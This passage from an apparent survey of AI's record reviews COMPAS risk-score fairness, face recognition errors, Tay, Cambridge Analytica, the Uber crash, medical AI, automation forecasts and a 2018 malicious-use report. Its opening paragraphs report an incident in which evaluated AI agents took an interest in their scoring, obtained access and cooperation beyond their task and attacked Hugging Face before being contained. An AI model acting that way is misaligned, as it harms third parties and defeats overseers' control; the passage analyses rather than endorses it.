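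The attack has features of both halves of the argument. The agents took an interest in the scoring, which Amodei and colleagues would have recognised as a route to reward hacking. They also obtained access and cooperation that their task did not give them, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected. But the evaluation had assigned them hacking tasks, so the attack is weak evidence about what agents with harmless tasks would do. About 500 of the agents did not take part. Investigators also have to infer an agent's aims from its messages and actions, which may not fully reveal what produced its behaviour.

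The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident was a failure of containment, but it fell well short of the permanent loss of control that Bostrom described. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company moved to contain the agents on 20 July, once it had identified them as the likely attackers. This was four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and a week after the attack ended. Wiener's warning about operators who learn too late when to switch a machine off describes that week better than the literature on superintelligence does.

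## Benefits and harms seen in systems already in use

Up to 2020, the evidence about loss of control over AI came from arguments and small experiments. Several other concerns were supported by real cases, with named victims and records that outsiders could check. Some of the benefits were also supported by real cases with checkable records. A few of these cases now look weaker than they did at the time.

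### A risk score for defendants

COMPAS is a commercial program that uses a long questionnaire and criminal records to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labeled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

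ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind its 2016 story *Machine Bias*. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, kept the people scored before trial, and searched public records for new arrests over the next two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Their final sample had 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

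| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that the right test was what a judge could infer from a score. Black and white defendants with medium or high scores were about equally likely to be arrested again.

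Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two standards conflict whenever the groups have different rates of reoffending. For any group and any yes-or-no prediction,

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\times(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. The tool flags people by labelling them as higher risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

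The identity follows from counting. In a group of $N$ people, $Np$ reoffend, and the tool correctly flags $Np(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $N(1-p)$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 35% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.35). In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 325 of them and about 217 of the other 500, a false positive rate of about 43%. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The tool flags 260 of them and about 173 of the other 600, a false positive rate of about 29%. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The gap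 in Broward County was wider, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black than white defendants who were later rearrested.

Chouldechova calculated that if a flag had to mean the same for both races, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level would leave about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend unflagged. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the meaning of a flag differ between groups. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, no method, including a human judge's own estimates, can meet all three of the fairness conditions they studied.

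This does not show that COMPAS is fair. The identity takes the base rates as given, and in Broward County these were rates of arrest. Chouldechova noted that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police caught Black offenders more often than white ones, the true base rates would be closer together than 51% and 39%, and the same score would not mean the same thing for both races. She also found that differences in age, sex, criminal record and seriousness of the charge explained only part of the gap in wrong flags. Adjusting for them reduced a Black defendant's odds of a wrong flag from 2.6 times a white defendant's to 1.7 times.

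In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted defendants by assessment date and found a mistake in ProPublica's data. The reporters had rightly dropped people assessed too late to have two full years of records, but they kept those who had been arrested again, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It does not change the false positive rates, because these depend only on people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's main finding still holds, but many researchers had used the faulty file to test their own methods.

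A fair test of COMPAS's benefit compares it with what judges would do without it. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that online volunteers who read short descriptions of Broward defendants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but the volunteers did worse on three other data sets. When only 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while volunteers who got no feedback on their answers were right 60% of the time. However, predicting that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time, so ranking people by risk is a better test. In one data set on released offenders, the half that a rival tool ranked as riskiest included 74% of those who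 later returned to prison. The volunteers' riskiest half included 58%, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

How judges used the scores matters more than how accurate the scores were. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. After the change, judges confined low-risk defendants much less often than they had confined similar people before, and high-risk defendants more often. The overall rate of confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because Black defendants had higher scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports similarly mixed results from more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where judges using a risk tool imposed much less jail time but still appeared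 to discriminate against Black offenders.

### Face analysis and face recognition

Risk scores went wrong partly because of the arrest records they were based on. In face-analysis software, a likely cause of errors was a shortage of examples. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested whether commercial software could tell men from women in photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen for their many women members and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale of skin type. The researchers then ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese supplier.

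"Gender Shades", a 2018 paper by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three commercial products that classify gender from photographs of faces. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%. None got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. The portraits were evenly lit and faced the camera, so most real photographs would be harder. Buolamwini and Gebru also showed how such a failure could escape notice. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a set of test photographs published by the US government, so a program could misclassify every one of them and still be right about 95% of the time.

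Changes in technology companies' products are easier to check than the ethics principles they published in these years. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test from the first audit and found that all three companies it had covered had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. Publicly naming the companies probably had an effect on them but not on their competitors.

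Amazon objected that guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising who the person is, and that the results were not evidence about the second. The distinction is correct, and many people who cited *Gender Shades* missed it. However, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology then tested recognition directly in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), in which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka examined 189 programs using photographs of more than eight million people. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some of the most accurate programs showed much smaller differences, so large disparities were not inevitable.

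In January 2020, Detroit police made the first publicly known wrongful arrest based on face recognition. They arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after software matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurred image of a shoplifter. That year IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to US police, but many forces bought from other suppliers. The Washington Post counted at least eight such arrests in the United States by January 2025. Ordinary police work would have prevented most of them, and better software would have prevented some. The Post reported that officers had often skipped basic checks, such as whether the suspect had an alibi.

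Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2018, but racial disparities persist in systems that police use. In December 2025 the British government released tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the software that searches the national police database. At one setting, the software produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. A month later the government announced plans to increase the number of police vans with live face recognition from 10 to 50. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats.

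### Tay and Cambridge Analytica

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users found that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and within hours it was posting racist abuse and praise of Hitler. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, wrote that his staff had tested Tay under many conditions but had overlooked this kind of coordinated attack. He added that XiaoIce, a similar chatbot in China, had about 40 million users.

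Some of the worst posts by Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, simply repeated what users had written. Microsoft never published enough detail to show how much the program had learned, though people often described it as a machine that learned to be racist. The case shows more clearly that tests with cooperative users reveal little about how a chatbot will respond to hostile ones. The success of XiaoIce in China had misled Microsoft about how a chatbot would fare on Twitter. Tay exposed this problem without causing harm more serious than offence and embarrassment.

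Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, caused far more alarm. In March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times reported that it had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had collected the data through a personality quiz and passed it to the firm. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, and Facebook's rules at the time let it collect information about their friends as well. Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million people. The firm wanted a model to predict personality from the pages people had "liked", so that it could show anxious voters one advertisement and outgoing voters another.

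The breach of privacy is well established. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle US charges about its handling of personal data, including the data that went to Kogan. But there are problems with each step of the claim that the targeting changed votes.

The predictions were inaccurate for individuals. Kogan told the US Senate that his scores were far more likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong than all five right. The firm may not have used them in Donald Trump's campaign, where they would have mattered most. Its executives conceded to the New York Times in 2017 that they did not use personality profiles there. Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, concluded in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly standard ones using widely available software, and that some of its own staff had doubted the methods.

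The best evidence that such targeting worked came from advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues showed Facebook advertisements to about 3.5 million people. Advertisements that matched a person's likely personality got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. However, the 50% figure came from a campaign for beauty products that reached about three million people and led to 390 purchases. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out that Facebook's own software had chosen which users saw each advertisement, so the groups might have differed in other ways.

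Votes are harder to influence than make-up purchases. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on US campaigns and estimated that contacting voters had, on average, no effect on their choice of candidate in general elections. Later language models made it cheap to write thousands of different messages, but Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its untailored ones. Cambridge Analytica was probably better at convincing people that its methods worked than at changing votes, and critics who believed its claims helped to spread them.

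### The Uber crash and automated driving

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left ample time to stop. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between these labels several times. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds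 before impact, it waited another second before braking, a delay the engineers had added to prevent needless hard stops. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs.

The investigators found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. They also blamed Uber's weak safety management. The company had cut the operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked whether the remaining operator was paying attention, although people are known to lose concentration when a machine does nearly all the work. Arizona had hardly supervised the tests. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

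This was an accident as Amodei and colleagues used the term in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, since the design left out something that happens on real roads every day. It also shows why a person in the driving seat may be a weak safeguard, which matters for any proposal to make AI safe by having someone watch it.

By 2025 there was also real evidence of benefits. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles driven by cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, with nobody at the wheel. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's own figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, show a 91% reduction. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the result applies only to the places where it operates, but the crash reports are public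 and the difference is large.

Other companies' cars may be much less safe. A car from Cruise, Waymo's main rival, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise about a year later, in December 2024. Waymo itself recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and federal investigators opened an inquiry the next month.

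### Medical images

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Treatment can usually prevent this if a specialist sees the damage in time, but many countries have too few specialists. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) at Google trained a network on 128,175 photographs of retinas that eye doctors had graded. They then tested it on two new sets of photographs and compared its results with the majority view of a panel of ophthalmologists. At one setting, the network caught 90% of the cases needing referral in the first set and 87% in the second, and it correctly cleared about 98% of the others.

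Early in 2017, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues at Stanford reported similar success with skin cancer. They took a network that already classified everyday photographs and trained it further on 129,450 images of skin conditions. It did as well as 21 dermatologists at telling cancers from harmless growths in images where a biopsy had confirmed the diagnosis. But the dermatologists saw only the image, and could not touch the skin or ask how long the growth had been there. Members of the team later reported that their network was more likely to classify a growth as malignant if the picture included a ruler, since doctors tend to measure the growths that worry them.

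*Gender Shades* raised a further problem with the skin-cancer result. Nobody could measure how accuracy varied with skin colour unless the images were labelled for it. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 labelled images and tested three skin-disease programs on them. All three did worse on dark skin than on light skin.

Google took its software for detecting diabetic retinopathy to clinics in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software could answer within minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes observations of and interviews with nurses at 11 clinics. Some clinics had no room they could darken, so the photographs came out dim. Of 1,838 images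 from the first six months, the software rejected 21% as too poor to grade, including some that nurses thought they could read themselves.

The clinics had to refer these patients to a specialist, often at a hospital some distance away, even if they had no sign of disease. Nurses knew that a patient could lose a day's work because of a referral, and some discouraged people from taking part. Slow internet connections also caused queues. None of these problems could have appeared in the 2016 test, because its researchers used existing photographs and did not refer any patients.

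In a later study from the Thai project, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) followed more than 7,600 patients at nine clinics, with specialists checking the software's results. The software caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who graded the same images. It therefore worked in ordinary clinics when people supported it properly, although neither study measured whether fewer patients went blind.

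In medical imaging, the evidence that accurate AI also benefits patients has improved most in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to AI software that decided which scans needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often dangerous. The final results, published in January 2026, showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that the software did no harm while saving a great deal of work.

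By mid-2025, US regulators had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Radiologists remained in demand despite forecasts that they would soon be redundant. Few of these devices have been through a trial like MASAI. Using AI may also make doctors less skilled at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths. Doctors working without the software found such growths in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

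### From single cases to rates

A single well-documented AI failure proves that such a failure is possible but is weak evidence of how often it happens, and lists of failures can be even more misleading about frequency. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) listed 16 AI failures from 1959 to 2016, including Tay, COMPAS and the one game that AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol, and described the timeline as showing an exponential trend. Ten of the 16 dated from 2015 and 2016, but by then companies were also releasing many more AI products, and journalists were looking for stories about them. The list included only the first failure of each type, so it could not show whether any type was becoming more frequent.

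Estimating the rate of a harm requires knowing how many times it could have occurred. Uber's cars had driven themselves roughly three million miles before the fatal crash in Tempe. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. With one death in Uber's total distance, the 95% confidence interval for its true death rate runs from slightly below the human rate to more than 100 times that rate. The crash therefore showed very little about whether automated cars are more dangerous than human drivers, although it showed a great deal about Uber's software and management.

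Showing that a system reduces a rare harm takes even more data. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people less often than human drivers do. Waymo's 127 million miles are enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers, but not its death rate, because deaths are much rarer than injuries.

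Nobody can calculate a rate for wrongful arrests, because police forces do not publish how many searches they run or how many lead to an arrest. The eight known cases are a minimum. The known benefits are an equally selective sample, because developers usually decide which trials to run and have more reason to publicise the successful ones.

Research on risk scores is further along because many courts adopted similar tools and kept records. A review from UMass Chan Medical School found ten articles in which the tools made no difference to racial or ethnic disparities, eight in which disparities shrank, and three in which they may have grown. In one of those three, white people on probation received the longer sentences. Overall, the review doesn't show that such scores widen racial gaps in punishment, as one might conclude they do from Broward County alone.

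## Forecasts of growth, job losses and misuse

Researchers could try to count the harms that existing AI systems had caused, using court records and carmakers' crash reports, but they had no comparable data on how AI would affect employment, economic growth or crime over the next ten or twenty years. Forecasters had to start from expert judgement, and some used it to build a statistical or economic model. Journalists usually quoted the resulting number without describing the method.

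### The 47% figure

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked how much existing US work could be taken over by computers. They used O\*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks and the abilities they require. Matching it to employment statistics gave them a dataset of 702 occupations covering about 138 million jobs.

They first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand. After reading each occupation's description, they labelled it 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about.

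To cover the other 632, they needed features that O\*NET measured for every occupation. They picked nine that represented abilities they thought machines would lack for another decade or two. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence. O\*NET scores each ability by level. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level and open-heart surgery a high one.

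A classifier then learned how the nine features went together with the labels. It gave each occupation a score $f$ and converted the score into a probability:

$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 0.85 gives 70%, and a score of 3.9, the result for bookkeeping clerks, gives 98%. The classifier was a Gaussian process, a method that assumes occupations with similar features have similar scores but does not fix the shape of the relationship between features and scores in advance, so originality could matter a great deal in one kind of job and hardly at all in another. For an occupation unlike any of the 70, the probability moves towards 50%.

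Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70%. These occupations accounted for 47% of US jobs, or about 65 million. They included most work in transport, office support and production, and much sales and service work.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, over 100 random splits. Given one occupation with each label, it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine features, but they could still have been wrong, because the same people had labelled both halves.

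The 47% figure is an estimate of technical susceptibility. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs. But other parts of the paper read more like a forecast of job losses. They described most workers in transport and office support as likely to be replaced, and suggested treating the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the riskiest jobs going first, perhaps within a decade or two. (AI researchers in surveys gave much later dates for the automation of all work.) Years later, Hyee still called the figure a prediction in *Technological change and the labour market*, a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

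### Why the OECD's estimates were lower

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, commissioned a reply to Frey and Osborne. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued that machines take over tasks, and objected that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same ones. Arntz and colleagues used PIAAC, an international survey in which individual workers describe what they do at work.

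| Study | What it rated | Share of jobs above 70% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | Whole occupations, United States | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues (2016) | Individual workers' jobs, 21 countries | 9% on average, 9% in the United States |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) | Individual workers' jobs, 32 countries | 14% on average, 10% in the United States |

PIAAC's occupational codes were too broad to match each American worker to just one of the 702 occupations, so Arntz and colleagues gave each worker several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities. They fitted a model that predicted these probabilities from the worker's tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the probabilities closest to the model's predictions and refitted the model, repeating both steps until the weights stopped changing. They applied the final model to workers in the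 other countries.

Their examples show why the estimates fell. Frey and Osborne gave a 98% chance that bookkeeping clerks' jobs could be automated, but only 24% of those clerks worked without any group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the chance was 92%, but only 4% worked without either.

This is a good objection to rating whole occupations, but it does not justify the whole drop from 47% to 9%. Cashiers deal with customers face to face, yet Frey and Osborne had already pointed out that self-service tills were replacing them. The lower estimate also has a statistical problem, because predictions from a model like this usually bunch closer to the average than the values the model was fitted to. Suppose half of all workers have a risk of 90% and half 10%. If the survey answers only partly distinguish the two groups, the model might predict 65% and 35%. Average risk would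 still be 50%, but the share of workers above the 70% line would fall from half to none.

In *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini of the OECD tried to fix the matching problem. They went back to the original expert labels and used PIAAC's Canadian sample because it had finer occupational codes, as Quintini (2019) explained in a talk on the study, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*. According to GeekWire, they argued that their result was more realistic because it drew on 4,656 individual workers, compared with 70 data points in 2013. The extra workers give better information about how jobs vary, but not about what machines can do, since all three studies got that from the same 70 labels.

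The choice of risk threshold matters almost as much as the method. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) put the 14% at more than 66 million jobs and presented it as good news. Another 32% of jobs had a risk between 50% and 70%. The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) added the two groups to get about 210 million jobs, or 46% of the total, which is nearly the old headline figure. The OECD's *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018) described the middle group as facing significant change and said that one in seven jobs might be lost.

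### The radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Deena Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reported that American hospitals were still training radiologists and offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Vacancy rates were also at record highs, and average pay was $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015. In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

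Software did get better at reading many kinds of scan, as the MASAI trial showed for mammograms. But most products detect only a few conditions, and they often do worse in hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. Mousa also cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Faster reading makes scans cheaper and quicker to get, so doctors order more of them. Arntz and colleagues had given similar reasons for not treating an automatable task as a lost job.

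### PwC's $15.7 trillion

The best-known estimate of AI's economic benefits came from PwC, a large accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on using AI. PwC launched the estimate in June 2017 at a World Economic Forum meeting in China, and Chainey (2017) summarised it for the Forum in *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030*. PwC expected AI to make world output 14% higher in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion, more than China and India then produced together.

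PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) based its forecast on the difference between running an economic model with AI and without it. PwC's analysts used statistics on past investment to estimate how AI would affect productivity, and they used a separate study of which jobs computers could do. They also built an "AI impact index" by rating nearly 300 possible uses of AI for how far each would improve a product, tailor it to the customer or save time. The analysts fed the results into a computable general equilibrium model, a large set of equations in which households, firms and governments trade and prices adjust until supply matches demand.

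Much of the gain depended on those ratings. PwC's *Sizing the prize* attributed 58% of the 2030 gain to consumers buying more because products had improved, although nobody had data on how much more people would spend on products that did not yet exist. Consulting.us' *AI set to add potential $15.7 trillion to global economy* put that share at $9.1 trillion. Higher productivity accounted for the remaining $6.6 trillion.

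A deeper problem is that PwC assumed technology would keep improving at its historical average rate without AI, and added AI's effect on top. But past growth already includes the effects of electricity, computers and the internet. If AI is simply the next such technology, it may be what keeps growth at its average, and little of the 14% would be extra. PwC acknowledged that it could not easily separate the two cases.

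A 14% gain spread over the 13 years from 2017 is about one percentage point of extra growth a year. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a far smaller gain, with AI raising US output by between about 1% and 1.6% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably affect by the average cost saving on each. This method leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, so his estimate could easily be too low. PwC had a commercial reason to give a high figure, and it opened its page for the study by asking businesses how they could "capitalise".

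The extra percentage point of growth that PwC forecast has not appeared in world figures so far. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.3% in 2024, compared with an average of 3.7% from 2000 to 2019. This does not refute the forecast, because the pandemic and wars reduced growth, and nobody can observe how much the world economy would have grown without AI. The forecast will be nearly as hard to check in 2030.

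### Jobs and productivity up to 2026

The job estimates are easier to check. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared Nedelkoska and Quintini's risk ratings with employment growth in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew in every country, partly because of recovery from the financial crisis. It grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half, so the ratings helped to identify slow-growing occupations, though with large exceptions. Food preparation assistants, for example, had the highest risk of all, with half of their jobs above the 70% line, but the second-fastest growth. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth than others.

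Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers with little education. By contrast, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2021) later found that the occupations most exposed to progress in AI were mostly highly skilled office jobs, such as managers, engineers and business professionals. Hyee reports no clear relationship between that exposure and employment growth from 2012 to 2019, but cautions that few firms were using AI then. *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (Lassébie and Quintini, 2022) found that technology could now take over several advanced mental skills. But even in the occupations at highest risk of automation, only 18% to 27% of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable.

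Frey and Osborne also expected machines to take over legal writing and truck driving soon, but not persuasion. Language models now draft legal documents, but driverless trucks were still rare in 2025. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that did not end in a tie.

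Studies of language models and employment appear to disagree. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had no such fall. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no change in earnings or hours, ruling out average effects larger than about 1%.

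Both results could be right. A firm can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone, and a fall confined to people in their early twenties would hardly change an average across all ages. The American result is harder to attribute to AI because interest rates had risen sharply and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm, but a firm facing higher borrowing costs may cut its junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

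For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

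Evidence on individual tasks has changed quickly. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks, which 16 experienced developers did on software they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. METR estimated in a February 2026 follow-up that developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The follow-up probably underestimated the benefit, because many developers had become unwilling to do tasks without AI, and those who gained most were the most likely to refuse.

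In 2013, Frey and Osborne claimed that machines could do the work of 47% of American jobs within a "decade or two", a period that has not yet ended. Nothing close to that share of jobs has disappeared, and unemployment was still below 5% in early 2026. But their claim was about what machines could do, and for office jobs it is closer to the truth than it was in 2013.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

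*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin led the work, and 26 people from 14 institutions wrote it, including university centres on catastrophic risk, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They considered techniques that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and reasoned about what an attacker could do with them if nobody built adequate defences. They gave no probabilities and no headline number that could be checked, and they still disagreed on some points.

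They predicted three changes in the threats that societies face:

- **Existing threats would expand.** Tricking a particular person into opening a harmful link takes research and careful writing, so criminals had to choose between a few tailored messages and many crude ones. Software that did the research and the writing would remove that choice. Researchers at the security company ZeroFOX had already built a program that wrote tailored tweets, and at least 30% of the 90 users in their test clicked on its links.
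- **New threats would appear.** Attackers could do things that no person can, such as imitating someone's voice convincingly or controlling a large swarm of drones. They could also exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves, for example by altering a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.
- **The typical attack would change.** Attacks would become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

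The report sorted the dangers into digital, physical and political security, and illustrated each with an invented story. In the digital story, the administrator of a security system clicks on a model train brochure that software has generated from her online profile. In the physical story, an assassin slips a cleaning robot in among a ministry's own, and it sweeps floors until it recognises the finance minister and explodes. Physical attacks overlapped with the concerns of the campaign against autonomous weapons. In the political story, a government arrests a man who complains online about corruption after software flags him as a likely troublemaker.

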